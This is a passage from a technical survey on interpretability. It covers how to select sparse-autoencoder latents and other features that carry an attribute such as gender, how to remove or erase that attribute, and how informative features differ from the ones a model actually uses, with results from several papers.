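| STL-10 (objects and animals) | 37.84% | 33.12% | 47.15% | 48.88% |

The Gaussian compromise did much better than mRMR on all three datasets, and even relevance ranking beat mRMR. The Gaussian compromise's advantage over sparse logistic regression was less clear. Across 48 combinations of dataset, classifier and number of features, the Gaussian compromise was among the best three methods 35 times and sparse logistic regression 22 times, but sparse logistic regression came first more often, 14 times to 10. With only ten features on the pedestrian data, relevance ranking also beat the Gaussian compromise, by 92.35% to 89.76% with the same classifier.

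For an audit, a maximised upper bound is harder to interpret than a maximised lower bound, because a high score does not guarantee that the selected features carry much information. The bound is also valid only if the activations in each class are Gaussian. Once every candidate reaches the cap, the criterion cannot distinguish between them, and in the experiments the remaining features were chosen at random.

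### A bound from single-feature counts

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan use the same kind of lower bound as intrinsic probing, but their classifier needs no training. In the simpler of their two versions it is naive Bayes:

q(a | x_S) ∝ p(a) Π p(x_j | a)

where the product runs over the selected features. Each factor comes from a table of one feature against the attribute, so the tables stay small however large the set becomes. The bound is exact if the features are independent given A. For F1 and F3 it gives the correct 0.636 bits.

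The criterion has no term that penalizes overlap, but adding a copy of a selected feature still lowers the bound. After F1 is selected, adding its copy F2 raises naive Bayes's confidence from 90% to 98.8%, because the classifier counts the copy as new evidence, but it is still wrong on 10% of inputs. The bound falls from 0.531 to 0.348 bits, so the search ranks F2 below F3 and even below the coin, which leaves the bound unchanged.

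Latents that divide an attribute between them violate the independence assumption, but the bound estimates their gains more accurately than the pairwise criteria do. With the weapons latent selected, adding the fraud latent raises the bound by 0.53 bits. The true gain is 0.69 bits, and the latent's mRMR score was only 0.19. When ten latents split an attribute equally, adding the last one raises the bound by 0.11 bits. This is about twice its JMI score but less than half the true gain of 0.24 bits.

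Naive Bayes cannot represent an exclusive-or because each factor involves only one feature. In the other version, the factor for a new feature is the geometric mean of its probabilities given A and each earlier feature. This version can detect the second feature of an exclusive-or once it has selected the first. But it still picks the most relevant feature first, so it has the same trouble finding the first feature of the pair.

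When no candidate raises the bound, the algorithm sets the selected features aside and starts a new group from the remaining ones. It repeats this until it has enough features in total. A copy of F1 would then be the first pick of the second group, so an auditor who wants a short list without repeats could stop once the first group is complete.

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan also tested the naive Bayes version on the 17 datasets from their comparison of mRMR, JMI and CMIM. Its error was significantly lower than mRMR's on 11 datasets and significantly higher on two. Against JMI, it was significantly lower on 10 and higher on one, and against CMIM, lower on 10 and higher on none. The largest improvements over JMI were on Semeion, a set of handwritten digits (14.0% error against 24.8%), and on a colon cancer dataset (11.2% against 17.3%). The naive Bayes version takes about as long to run as mRMR.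 These results support scoring the whole set of features even with a crude model, at least on ordinary tabular data.

### Learned estimates of conditional information

A neural network can replace the fixed formula for the distribution. Many such estimators train a new network for each quantity, which is impractical when a search needs thousands of conditional scores. *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2019) trains its networks once for all the scores. In this method, a feature can be a whole time series, such as one neuron's activity over all the tokens of an answer.

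A separate network compresses each feature's series into a few numbers. One shared classifier predicts the attribute from these summaries with a random selection of features missing, much as in the latent-variable probe. The omissions are necessary because some features are copies of others. If all features were always present, the network for F2 could output nothing, since F1 already provides the same information, and F2 would appear irrelevant. An additional training term keeps two summaries close together only if they lead to similar predictions. After training, a nearest-neighbour method estimates conditional information from the summaries.

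Yang and colleagues use these estimates to look for a *Markov blanket*, a smallest set of features that leaves the others with nothing to add about A. Their search works as follows:

1. Start with all features and remove those without significant information about A on their own.
2. Remove any feature that adds nothing to some other remaining feature, then any that adds nothing to some pair of them, and so on up to a fixed group size.
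3. Test each removed feature again, this time given all the remaining ones together, and restore it if it adds information.

Given F1 and its copy F2, the search removes one and keeps the other. The first step removes features that cancel noise, such as the neuron for technical topics in the earlier example, but the last step recovers them. The search still loses an exclusive-or pair, because the first step removes both members and the last step tests each one without the other.

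The researchers tried the method on 10,000 hard drives, predicting failure from 36 measurements taken daily for 90 days. It selected seven measurements that predicted failure about as well as all 36, while a penalised neural network needed considerably more features to perform similarly. The seven include counts of mechanical movements, unreadable sectors and hours of use, which are plausible signs of wear. With 16,384 latents, however, comparing every latent with every other one could take up to 268 million tests, so the latents would first have to be filtered by relevance, which would again discard the noise-cancelling features.

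### Larger representations and sparse latents

Intrinsic probing needs little enough computation to be used on newer models. A layer of Gemma-2-2b has 2,304 neurons, so each covariance matrix would have about 2.7 million distinct entries, and a greedy search for 50 neurons would compute 113,975 scores. The prior would need different settings, because with the original ones and 1,000 inputs per class, the estimated variances would shrink to about 18% of their measured size.

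A Gaussian model fits SAE latents less well, because a typical latent is zero on most inputs. If a latent never fires on the training inputs without the attribute, its estimated variance there is zero, and a single firing on a held-out input without the attribute adds an unlimited number of bits to the loss unless the prior keeps the variance above zero. Storage is manageable, since a covariance matrix for 16,384 latents has 134 million distinct entries and takes about a gigabyte for each value of the attribute.

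The latent-variable probe sets missing features to zero, which is also a latent's value when it does not fire. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish a latent that did not fire from one left out of the subset, even though not firing can be evidence about the attribute. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their classifier a list of which features are present, and the latent-variable probe could use the same list.

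For latents recorded as on or off, the naive Bayes bound is probably the easiest of these methods to try first. It needs only each latent's firing rate in each class, penalises near-copies, and gives reasonable credit to latents that split an attribute between them. As with single-feature scores, one should measure the final result on fresh inputs.

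## Selecting features in order to remove an attribute

The criteria so far measure how well a set of features predicts the attribute. When the goal is to remove the attribute, the criterion should instead measure how much information the remaining features carry about it, which reverses some of the earlier advice about near-copies.

### The smallest set and all the carriers

An ideal selection method for predicting A would, with unlimited data, return a Markov blanket, a set of features that makes the others redundant and from which no feature can be removed without losing information about A. A *carrier* is any feature that adds information about A to at least one set of other features, including the empty set. The four-feature example has two Markov blankets (F1 with F3, and F2 with F3) but three carriers (F1, F2 and F3).

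By the chain rule, deleting a set R leaves

I(rest; A) = I(all features; A) − I(X_R; A | rest)

Deletion therefore takes away only the information that the remaining features cannot supply. In bits:

| Deleted set | Information in the set | Information left after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.531 | 0.636 |
| F1 and F3 (chosen by mRMR and CMIM) | 0.636 | 0.531 |
| F1 and F2 (chosen by relevance ranking) | 0.531 | 0.278 |
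| F1, F2 and F3 | 0.636 | 0 |

F1 and F3 together contain all the information the features carry about A, but deleting them leaves 0.531 bits of it in the copy, F2. Ranking by relevance picks the copy, which makes it worse than mRMR and CMIM for prediction but better for removal.

Copies cause the same difficulty for removal that exclusive-or causes for selection. Suppose we delete features greedily, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduces the remaining information about the attribute. We delete F3 first, which removes 0.105 bits. Deleting either F1 or F2 alone then removes nothing, so both tie with the coin F4. Removing the last 0.531 bits requires deleting F1 and F2 together.

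Deleting all carriers always removes all information about A. If the remaining features had any such information, adding them one at a time would increase the total at some step, and the feature added at that step would be a carrier. But deleting all carriers can be more than necessary. In the noise-cancelling example, A + N and N are both carriers, although N reveals nothing about A once A + N is gone. If N stands for whether a topic is technical, deleting it too would damage the representation for no benefit. With an exclusive-or pair, deleting either member is enough.

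### Deleting in rounds

An obvious remedy for copies is to repeat the selection:

1. Select features until no remaining one adds information about A.
2. Set the selected features to a constant.
3. Check whether the remaining features still carry information about A. If they do, return to step 1.

In the four-feature example, the first round deletes F1 and F3, the second deletes F2, and the third finds only the coin and stops, so the deleted features are exactly the carriers. But a criterion that avoids copies selects only one feature per round from a group of copies, so deleting a group of 50 would take 50 rounds. It is quicker to delete every feature whose relevance exceeds a permutation threshold and then search the remaining features.

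The procedure can stop too early if step 3 tests features individually. It would leave an exclusive-or pair in place, even though the two features together carry a full bit of information about the attribute. Many weak features are probably a more common problem. Suppose 500 features each agree with a balanced attribute A on 52% of inputs, independently of each other given A. Each carries about 0.0012 bits, below the threshold of roughly 0.0032 bits for 5,000 labelled inputs, so none would be selected. But a majority vote of all 500 would predict A correctly on about 81% of inputs.

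Step 3 therefore needs a new probe, preferably nonlinear, that uses all the remaining features at once. If the probe beats the base rate on fresh inputs, the features still contain information about the attribute. If it doesn't, the information may be gone, or the probe may be unable to find it.

The attribute can also remain outside the SAE latents. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation vector differs from the original, and this difference is called the reconstruction error. In the removal tests of SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues add this error back after zeroing the chosen latents, so that the vector loses only what those latents contributed. Bărbălau and colleagues achieved the same effect in their test of the standard method of zeroing latents by subtracting the selected latents' contribution from the original vector. This keeps the damage small, but any gender information in the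 error stays in the vector, even if one zeroes every latent that carries gender.

### Removing gender from CLIP

Bărbălau and colleagues compared several ways to select and remove the gender latents of their CLIP autoencoder. They always selected 16 of the 16,384 latents. One method trained a logistic regression to predict gender from all latents and took those with the largest absolute weights. Another scored each latent separately by the Wasserstein distance between its values for men and for women, then ranked the latents by that score.

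To remove the attribute, they either zeroed the selected latents or projected the image vectors. A latent's encoder weights form a direction in CLIP's vector space, and the latent responds to how far an image vector points in that direction. Projection removes the vector's component along the selected latents' directions.

They measured fairness on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, by retrieving 500 images for a query and computing the KL divergence between the shares of men and women in those images and the shares in the whole dataset. A divergence of 0 means that the retrieved images have the same shares as the dataset. They measured damage by the AUROC for hair colour in the group where it was lowest, such as blonde women.

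| Selection | Removal | KL divergence | Worst-group AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Linear probe | Zeroing | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Wasserstein | Zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Linear probe | Projection | 0.056 | 0.632 |
| Wasserstein | Projection | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Linear probe | Projection with interpolation | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| Wasserstein | Projection with interpolation | 0.079 | 0.752 |

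With projection, the Wasserstein ranking leaves a lower divergence than the linear probe (0.035 against 0.056). This could be because selecting for removal differs from selecting for prediction. The probe had an L2 penalty, which divides the weight among similar latents, so a gender latent with several near-copies would rank lower than one without any. The Wasserstein ranking does not account for overlap, so it keeps the copies. Bărbălau and colleagues did not test this explanation. On FairFace, a dataset of faces balanced by demographic group, the probe did slightly better (0.042 against 0.048), and they conclude that no selection method is best everywhere.

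Both projections reduce the worst-group AUROC by more than 0.12. Bărbălau and colleagues attribute this to what the latents encode, which in their view is not "male" or "female" but "human + male" and "human + female". Let h be the direction for human traits, including hair, and g the direction for gender. Two such latents then have the directions

e₁ = h + g

e₂ = h − g

Projecting out both e₁ and e₂ removes h as well as g, because h and g are each a combination of e₁ and e₂. The difference e₁ − e₂ = 2g contains only gender, and their interpolation step uses this idea. They train a logistic regression to predict gender from the 16 selected latents, sum the encoder directions using the regression weights, and remove only the resulting direction. The latents for men and women get weights of opposite sign, so the shared human part should cancel.

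Interpolation restores the AUROC almost completely, as this account predicts. It also loses more than half of the fairness gain, with the divergence rising from 0.035 to 0.079. Removing one direction instead of 16 should shrink both the AUROC loss and the fairness gain whatever the latents encode, so the table only weakly supports the "human + male" view.

A comparison with an ordinary classifier supports selecting latents first. When Bărbălau and colleagues trained a classifier on the whole image vector and projected out its direction, the divergence was 0.146, higher than with no debiasing. They suggest that restricting the direction to a few gender latents keeps it from picking up accidental correlations in the data.

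The paper claims an improvement by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional use of SAEs, which here means zeroing the latents chosen by the linear probe. That method more than doubled the imbalance, and its results varied a lot between runs (0.260 ± 0.154). Compared with the unmodified CLIP vectors, the final method reduces the divergence by a factor of 1.4.

These measurements depend on how the vectors affect retrieval and hair-colour classification, so none of them shows how much gender information remains. The paper also lists practical limits: interpolation works only for binary attributes, each new model needs its own SAE, and the method does not address the known risk that reducing one bias amplifies another.

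### Removal tests with a biased classifier

SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes an unwanted signal from a classifier by zeroing latents that a person judges irrelevant to the task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned it into an automatic test. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender, in the following way:

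1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all professors are men and all nurses are women. It can use either profession or gender.
2. Train a second probe to predict gender, and score each latent by its effect on that probe.
3. Zero the latents with the highest absolute scores.
4. Test the first classifier on balanced data, where gender does not help to predict profession.

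The score of a latent F is

score(F) = (d_F · w) × (mean activation with A − mean activation without A)

where d_F is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction and w holds the probe's weights. It is a mean difference multiplied by the latent's influence on the probe, a simple form of attribution. In a variant closer to the original SHIFT, they scored latents by their effect on the biased classifier itself and had a language model pick out the ones unrelated to profession.

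The overall result is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the largest possible one:

(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

In the small model Pythia-70M the classifier relied mostly on gender, so the experimenters removed gender. In Gemma-2-2B it relied mostly on profession, so they removed profession and checked whether it became better at gender. These are the accuracies on balanced data, before and after removal with the best SAE in each case:

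| Model | Professions | Signal removed | Accuracy on removed signal | Accuracy on the other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | Gender | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | Profession | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

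An accuracy of 52% means that this classifier has almost stopped responding to gender. Nobody retrained it after the removal, so the remaining features may still encode gender. In the four-feature example, a classifier that uses only F1 would drop to chance once F1 and F3 were zero, but a new classifier could use F2 and be right 90% of the time.

Marks and colleagues continued training on the same biased data after the removal, and their classifier reached 93% accuracy on profession, as high as one trained on unbiased data. So it did not relearn gender to any harmful degree. But by then it could already predict the labels from profession, so using gender again would have improved its predictions very little.

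Bias in Bios may also be too easy a test. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a critique with new experiments on Pythia-70M, most of the original result depends on latents that respond to single words. Zeroing all 55 latents from the original study gave 88.5% accuracy on profession overall and 76% in the worst group. Zeroing only the ten that act on the input words, before any layer has processed them, gave 85.6% and 72.3%. Zeroing only the other 45 gave a similar overall accuracy of 84%, but just 58.5% in the worst group.

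Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training text worked better than either, with 93.7% accuracy and 89.2% in the worst group, although this probe read an earlier layer. The post presents this as a criticism of the dataset rather than of SHIFT. One commenter adds that SHIFT can reveal a bias nobody has thought of, while deleting words requires knowing in advance which ones to delete.

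SAEBench includes this test, which it calls spurious correlation removal, and a second one called *targeted probe perturbation*. In the second test, experimenters train a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then zero the latents most important for one class. The score is high if that class's probe gets much worse while the others stay the same. This measures whether the classes have separate latents, which the first test does not. A high score does not always mean the latents are meaningful. In the 2024 experiments, an SAE with random weights scored relatively well unless a language model first filtered out uninterpretable latents. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because about 9,000 of its latents were active at a time.

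For most types of SAE, zeroing a fixed number of latents removes less of the unwanted signal as the SAE grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption spread the signal over more latents in larger SAEs. A fixed number is also a smaller share of a larger SAE, but they doubt that this is the only cause, because the decline also appeared when they compared different numbers of zeroed latents. The distinction between Markov blankets and carriers would predict the decline, since a larger SAE may have many more carriers of an attribute without providing more information about it.

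Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific latents at the same time, were an exception and mostly improved with size. In Pythia-160M, however, they had no clear advantage in this test.

### Fairer retrieval with the attribute still present

Two papers from 2026 that use SAEs to debias vision-language models also report how well one can predict the attribute. *SEM* trains Matryoshka SAEs with 16,384 latents on CLIP and examines captions such as "a photo of a female chef". Before any removal, a linear probe on the latents identified gender with 99.7% accuracy and race with 100%. This is unsurprising because the captions name these attributes, but it means that the SAE by itself does not hide either one.

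The latents partly separate gender from profession. The researchers trained a classifier for profession and then tried to predict gender from its outputs alone. They predicted gender correctly for 92.3% of captions when the classifier used CLIP's vectors and for 80.0% when it used the latents. Both are far above the 50% expected by chance, so the classifier's outputs still contain a lot of gender information.

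SEM scales latents up or down instead of deleting them, and it strengthens those that matter for the query. When it used only descriptions of men and women to find gender latents, the divergence for hair-colour queries on CelebA barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.172, but retrieval precision rose from 62.9% to 72.8%. Without the strengthening step, the divergence was 0.122 and precision was 64.1%, so strengthening the latents that matter for the query seems to preserve part of the bias. BendVLM, an earlier method that uses labelled images but no SAE, had a lower divergence of 0.028, with a precision of 65.6%.

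*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* switches off latents for gender, age or race and replaces the model's image vector, partly or fully, with the SAE's reconstruction. Classifiers predicted gender from the original vector with 95.9% accuracy, from a mixture with 95.2%, and from the reconstruction alone with 92.7%. If men and women are equally common in the test data, 92.7% implies at least 0.62 bits of information about gender, out of a possible 1. (The table describes the last case only as the SAE's reconstruction, so the gender latents may still have been active.)

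According to the paper, the drop is small because each image activates a different set of latents, so gender remains in the reconstruction but is no longer tied to fixed latents. If so, this would be a problem for any removal method that selects a fixed set.

The same paper has some evidence that latents for one attribute also carry information about another. Of 25 age latents, 40% responded mostly to one gender. In retrieval, switching off only the gender latents reduced the over-representation of one gender by 8.0%, and switching off only the age latents reduced it by 8.1%. Switching off the gender, age and race latents together reduced it by 11.4%. An auditor who selects only latents that a person would describe as "gender" could therefore miss many others that carry gender information. But switching off only the race latents gave a similar reduction, 7.9%, so part of the effect may come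 from changing the vectors, regardless of which latents are switched off. A control that switches off random latents would help to separate the two explanations.

Removing an attribute also affects a model's other abilities. For the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B, full replacement reduced the gender gap in answers to questions about occupations from 0.35 to 0.225, but the score on a perception benchmark fell from 1,205 to 931. With 60% replacement, the perception score was nearly unchanged at 1,188, but the gap fell only to 0.325.

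### Erasing an attribute without selecting features

If the only goal is to remove an attribute, one can change the whole activation vector instead of choosing features. This is called *concept erasure*. Most methods are linear, meaning they remove certain directions from the vector, much as the projection by Bărbălau and colleagues does.

The best known early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is a linear version of deleting in rounds. It trains a linear classifier for the attribute, projects out the classifier's direction, and trains another classifier on what remains. One round is rarely enough. For the two correlated neurons from the section on redundancy, the first round leaves a single number, and a classifier that uses it is still right on 77% of inputs, down from 91.3%. The second round removes that number too, so nothing the two neurons represented is left.

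LEACE (2023) avoids this waste by computing, in a single step, the smallest change to the vectors that makes the class averages equal. For the same two neurons, it keeps the stronger activation minus twice the weaker one. This combination has the same distribution with and without the attribute, so LEACE removes the attribute and keeps half of the representation. It also handles near-copies like F1 and F2, because a linear method changes all correlated features at once.

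Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) stress in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that linear methods protect only against linear probes. A nonlinear classifier can find the attribute in both an exclusive-or pair and the neuron for sentiment, but LEACE would not change either because their class averages are already equal.

F1 and F3 show how much can remain even after a change. Let each have the value +1 or −1. The only combination with equal class averages is

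0.6 × F1 − 0.8 × F3

Its value is −0.2 if both features are +1, 0.2 if both are −1, 1.4 if only F1 is +1, and −1.4 if only F3 is. These four values reveal F1 and F3 exactly, so all 0.636 bits are still there. A logistic regression finds nothing, yet guessing that the attribute is present whenever the number is negative is right on 80% of inputs. The linear guarantee therefore applies to a classifier's average loss and not necessarily to its accuracy. (Larger vectors with continuous values need not be this extreme.)

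Some linear methods do not need labels for the attribute. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, work with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where users write short descriptions of themselves. Let x be the vector of a post and h the vector of its author's self-description. They compute the average product

Ω = (1/N) Σ xᵢ hᵢᵀ

and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in x that vary most closely with the self-descriptions. They then project out the top k directions. The method needs no list of protected attributes and can reduce several biases at once, such as those related to gender, country and reputation on the site. In their experiments, it often matched or outperformed debiasing with explicit labels.

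How well such an indirect method works depends on how strongly the text is linked to the attribute. Shao and colleagues derive a lower bound on the correlation between the posts and the attribute from each one's correlation with the self-descriptions. If the relevant directions align perfectly and both of those correlations are 0.8, the posts and the attribute must have a correlation of at least 0.28, but the bound no longer guarantees any correlation when both are 0.7.

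Nonlinear erasure aims to make the new representation statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier can recover it. Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns x into a new vector r, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct x from r together with the label a. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × HSIC(r, a)

HSIC measures dependence and, with suitable settings, is zero only if the two variables are independent. Because the decoder also receives the label, the reconstruction can be good even if r omits the attribute, as long as r contains everything else.

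They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and r is independent of A, no other representation that is independent of A and computed from x keeps more information. For discrete variables the argument is short:

1. The encoder computes r from x, so all the information in r is about x: I(X;R) = H(R).
2. Because r is independent of A, H(R) = H(R|A).
3. Once A is known, x determines r and r determines x, so H(R|A) = H(X|A).
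4. For any other such representation R′, the first two steps also hold, but R′ may not determine x. Its information is therefore at most H(X|A).

The proof applies only if training succeeds completely, which it does not guarantee. In practice, training minimises an estimate of HSIC on a finite sample, so one still has to check the result with new probes. On Bias in Bios with BERT vectors, gender probes had 56% accuracy after erasure, about chance level, while probes for 28 professions had 74%. Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, reached 56% on profession at the same level of gender accuracy, or 61% when it used profession labels. With vectors from a Llama model, the new method's profession accuracy was 81%, but gender accuracy was about 63%, so some gender information was still available.

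| Method | What it removes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing selected latents | The contribution of those latents | None for the remaining latents or the reconstruction error |
| INLP | The directions of successive linear classifiers | Linear probes only, after enough rounds |
| LEACE | Differences between class averages | Linear probes only |
| Shao and colleagues | Directions that vary with a proxy text | Depends on how closely the proxy follows the attribute |
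| Obliviator | Nonlinear dependence | Limited; probes provide the evidence |
| Simai and colleagues | All dependence on the attribute | Any probe, if independence is actually achieved |

None of the erasure methods produces a list of features to inspect. An auditor who needs both to inspect features and to remove the attribute could select latents to understand how the attribute is represented, then remove it with an erasure method. The two steps do not have to use the same features.

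If the rest of a representation's content depends on an attribute, no method can remove the attribute without losing some of that content. Simai and colleagues assume in their theory that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute, an assumption they call idealised. If profession matched gender for 90% of people in a balanced dataset, a person's profession would provide 0.531 bits of information about their gender. A representation with no information about gender could then not identify profession reliably. When Simai and colleagues gradually increased the dependence between an attribute and the other content in a simulation, small amounts of dependence caused only small losses.

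## Informative features and features the model uses

A feature can carry a lot of information about an attribute and still have no effect on the model's output. Some auditors have questions about effects, such as whether a model treats people differently because of their gender, or which latent to switch off to prevent invented answers. Information-theoretic criteria cannot answer these questions, however accurate the estimates are.

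### What the joint distribution leaves open

The argument has two premises:

1. Every criterion, from relevance and mRMR to the exact score I(F;A|X_S), depends only on the joint distribution of the features and the attribute.
2. Two models can share that distribution and still respond differently when someone changes a feature.

If both are true, a criterion gives the two models identical scores even when different features drive their behaviour. We therefore cannot use the scores to determine which features each model relies on.

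The first premise follows from the definitions. It does not cover scores that already involve an intervention, such as the change in output when MinShap restores a latent. The second premise is true because, in any network, we can replace all the layers after the one with the features. The features and labels stay the same, but the new layers may ignore a feature that the old ones used.

Adding the model's outputs to the data does not fully solve the problem. Suppose one model outputs the value of F1 and another outputs the value of F2, a copy of F1. The two models give the same output on every natural input, but setting F1 to zero changes the first model's output on half of the inputs and never changes the second's.

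Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let x be an activation vector, g(x) the output that the rest of the model computes from it, and V the set of directions in which activations differ between inputs. Choose a vector ζ at right angles to all of V, and any observed activation x₁. Then define a second model by

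g′(x) = g(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

On every observed activation, the added term is zero, so the two models agree. But if an intervention shifts the activations by ū on average, its average effect differs between the models by ūᵀζ. Unless ū lies in V, one can choose ζ to give the effect any size and either sign. In the example with copies, g(x) is F1, and V contains only changes in which F1 and F2 move together. Taking ζ = (−1, 1) and x₁ = (0, 0) turns the first model into the second.

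If natural activations varied in every direction, no such ζ would exist. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so its activations varied in at most ten directions. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering intervention lay outside those directions. The researchers note that this describes only their sample, so more data could weaken the limit for scores that use the model's outputs. More data would not help scores that use only attribute labels, because replacing the later layers never changes those labels.

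### Intervention attribution

Anyone with access to a model's weights can compute something that the joint distribution does not contain, namely the gradient of the output. Guo and colleagues use it to define the *intervention attribution*:

attribution = average of Δ(x)ᵀ∇g(x)

Here Δ(x) is the change that an intervention makes to the activation vector, and ∇g(x) is how fast the output rises as each entry increases. If a latent contributes 3 units along its direction and the output rises by 0.2 per unit, the predicted effect of ablating it is −0.6. The gradient for every latent comes from one backward pass per prompt, the same calculation used in training.

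They compare this with a prediction from observation alone. A linear probe estimates how the output varies with a latent's activity across prompts, and one multiplies its slope by the size of the intervention. The two predictions can differ for three reasons:

- The output may respond along a curve, so that the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt.
- The latent's activity may rise and fall with other features, or with activity at other tokens, that affect the output but that the intervention leaves alone. This is what happens with F1 and F2.
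- Ablation makes the largest change where the latent is most active, and the output may be unusually sensitive there.

The experiments cover four models, each with one SAE, and eleven tasks such as recalling capitals, completing word patterns and doing arithmetic. The output is the log-probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose latents with FDFI, a feature-importance method that uses only activations and outputs. They used 7,063 prompts to choose the latents and 1,755 others to test them. The last two columns of the table show how often each method correctly predicted the sign of the effect of ablating a single latent, excluding ablations that had no effect.

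| Model | Latents in the SAE | Median size of attribution relative to probe slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores below 50% on sign, partly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts no effect for a latent that doesn't fire there. Among the 331 latents for which neither prediction is negligible, the probe and the attribution agree in sign for 217, or about two thirds. When they agree, the probe typically overstates the attribution by a factor of 7.5 to 11. The probe therefore predicts the size of an effect poorly and its direction with mediocre accuracy, a smaller failure than the percentages in the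 table suggest.

One worked example shows how a ranking can mislead. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that FDFI ranks first barely changes this probability, while ablating the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403. Yet ablating the top-ranked latent changes the activations four times as much. The researchers picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it isn't evidence of how common the problem is.

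### Where the first-order approximation ends

For very small steering interventions, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly in all 380 cases. This mostly confirms that the calculations are correct, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small change. Larger interventions are a stronger test. When Guo and colleagues shifted the activations by as much as a latent's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the correct sign for about 95% to 98% of the latents FDFI selected. But the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half of the attribution's size for 4% to 24% of these latents, depending on the model, and for 65% to 74% when the shift was five times as large.

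A probe can even predict the effect of an ablation more accurately than the gradient does. In another of the paper's examples, an activation x is 0 or 2 equally often, and the output is x²/4. Ablation sets x to 0, which lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs, so the average effect is −0.5. The gradient at x = 2 is 1, which predicts a change of −2 there and −1 on average, twice the real effect. The probe's slope is 0.5 and the average change in x is −1, so it correctly predicts −0.5. An auditor who plans a large intervention should therefore measure its effect on test inputs.

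Attribution is nevertheless a better way to choose latents for an intervention. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten latents per task and ablated them together on new prompts. For every combination of model and task, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes. They also had larger effects on average than FDFI's sets in three of the four models. Guo and colleagues did not test mutual information, although the theoretical limit applies to it too.

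A feature with a large effect on a model's output may not be specific to one attribute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used attribution to find the parts of five language models that matter for each of six tasks. When the parts were large components (attention heads and MLP blocks), ablating those selected for one task harmed it only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating those selected for other tasks. A second attribution method gave a difference of 5.4 points. Individual neurons were more specific to a task, but the neurons selected varied greatly between examples. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical example. An auditor therefore needs to test both whether a latent carries information about the attribute and whether it affects the output, since either can be true without the other.

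### Readable but not controllable

In one study of medical hallucination, detection worked better than control. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested three medical language models and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of medical questions. Linear probes on one layer's neurons detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86.

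The neurons with the highest individual AUROC outperformed random neurons only in small groups, mainly those below about 50. With around 300 neurons, random groups did as well. The top 50 neurons at two token positions also barely overlapped (a Jaccard index of at most 0.032), although the overall pattern of activity was similar. The signal is therefore highly redundant, and a list of the top neurons includes only some of the many that carry it.

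The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination by steering selected neurons, the main direction of variation, or the difference between the class averages. Steering the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.0002 to 0.0096. Stronger steering did not reliably make answers more or less accurate, and none of the 16 comparisons across models and datasets was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

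This is good evidence against a large effect but not a small one. Some comparisons had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers in the test data, and the interventions mainly targeted a single layer. Random neurons are also an imperfect control, because large random groups carry the hallucination signal too.

Redundancy could explain why steering failed, since changing some carriers of the information leaves the others in place. The model may also lack the medical fact needed to answer correctly. In that case, a neuron might respond to the model's uncertainty, but turning it down cannot supply the fact. Vankadaru and colleagues note that the earlier *H-Neurons* study, which did report causal effects, found the strongest effects on excessive compliance with users, not on factual hallucination.

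### Effects of several latents at once

Even when each latent's effect is known, the effect of changing several together may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Intervention attribution cannot represent this difference, because the attribution of a set is always the sum of its members' attributions.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far real effects depart from addition. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed different subsets of them, leaving the rest of the activation vector unchanged. They recorded an output g(S) for each set S of latents that they kept, such as the model's preference for "he" over "she". They then fitted the additive model

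g(S) ≈ c + Σ θᵢ, summed over every latent i in S

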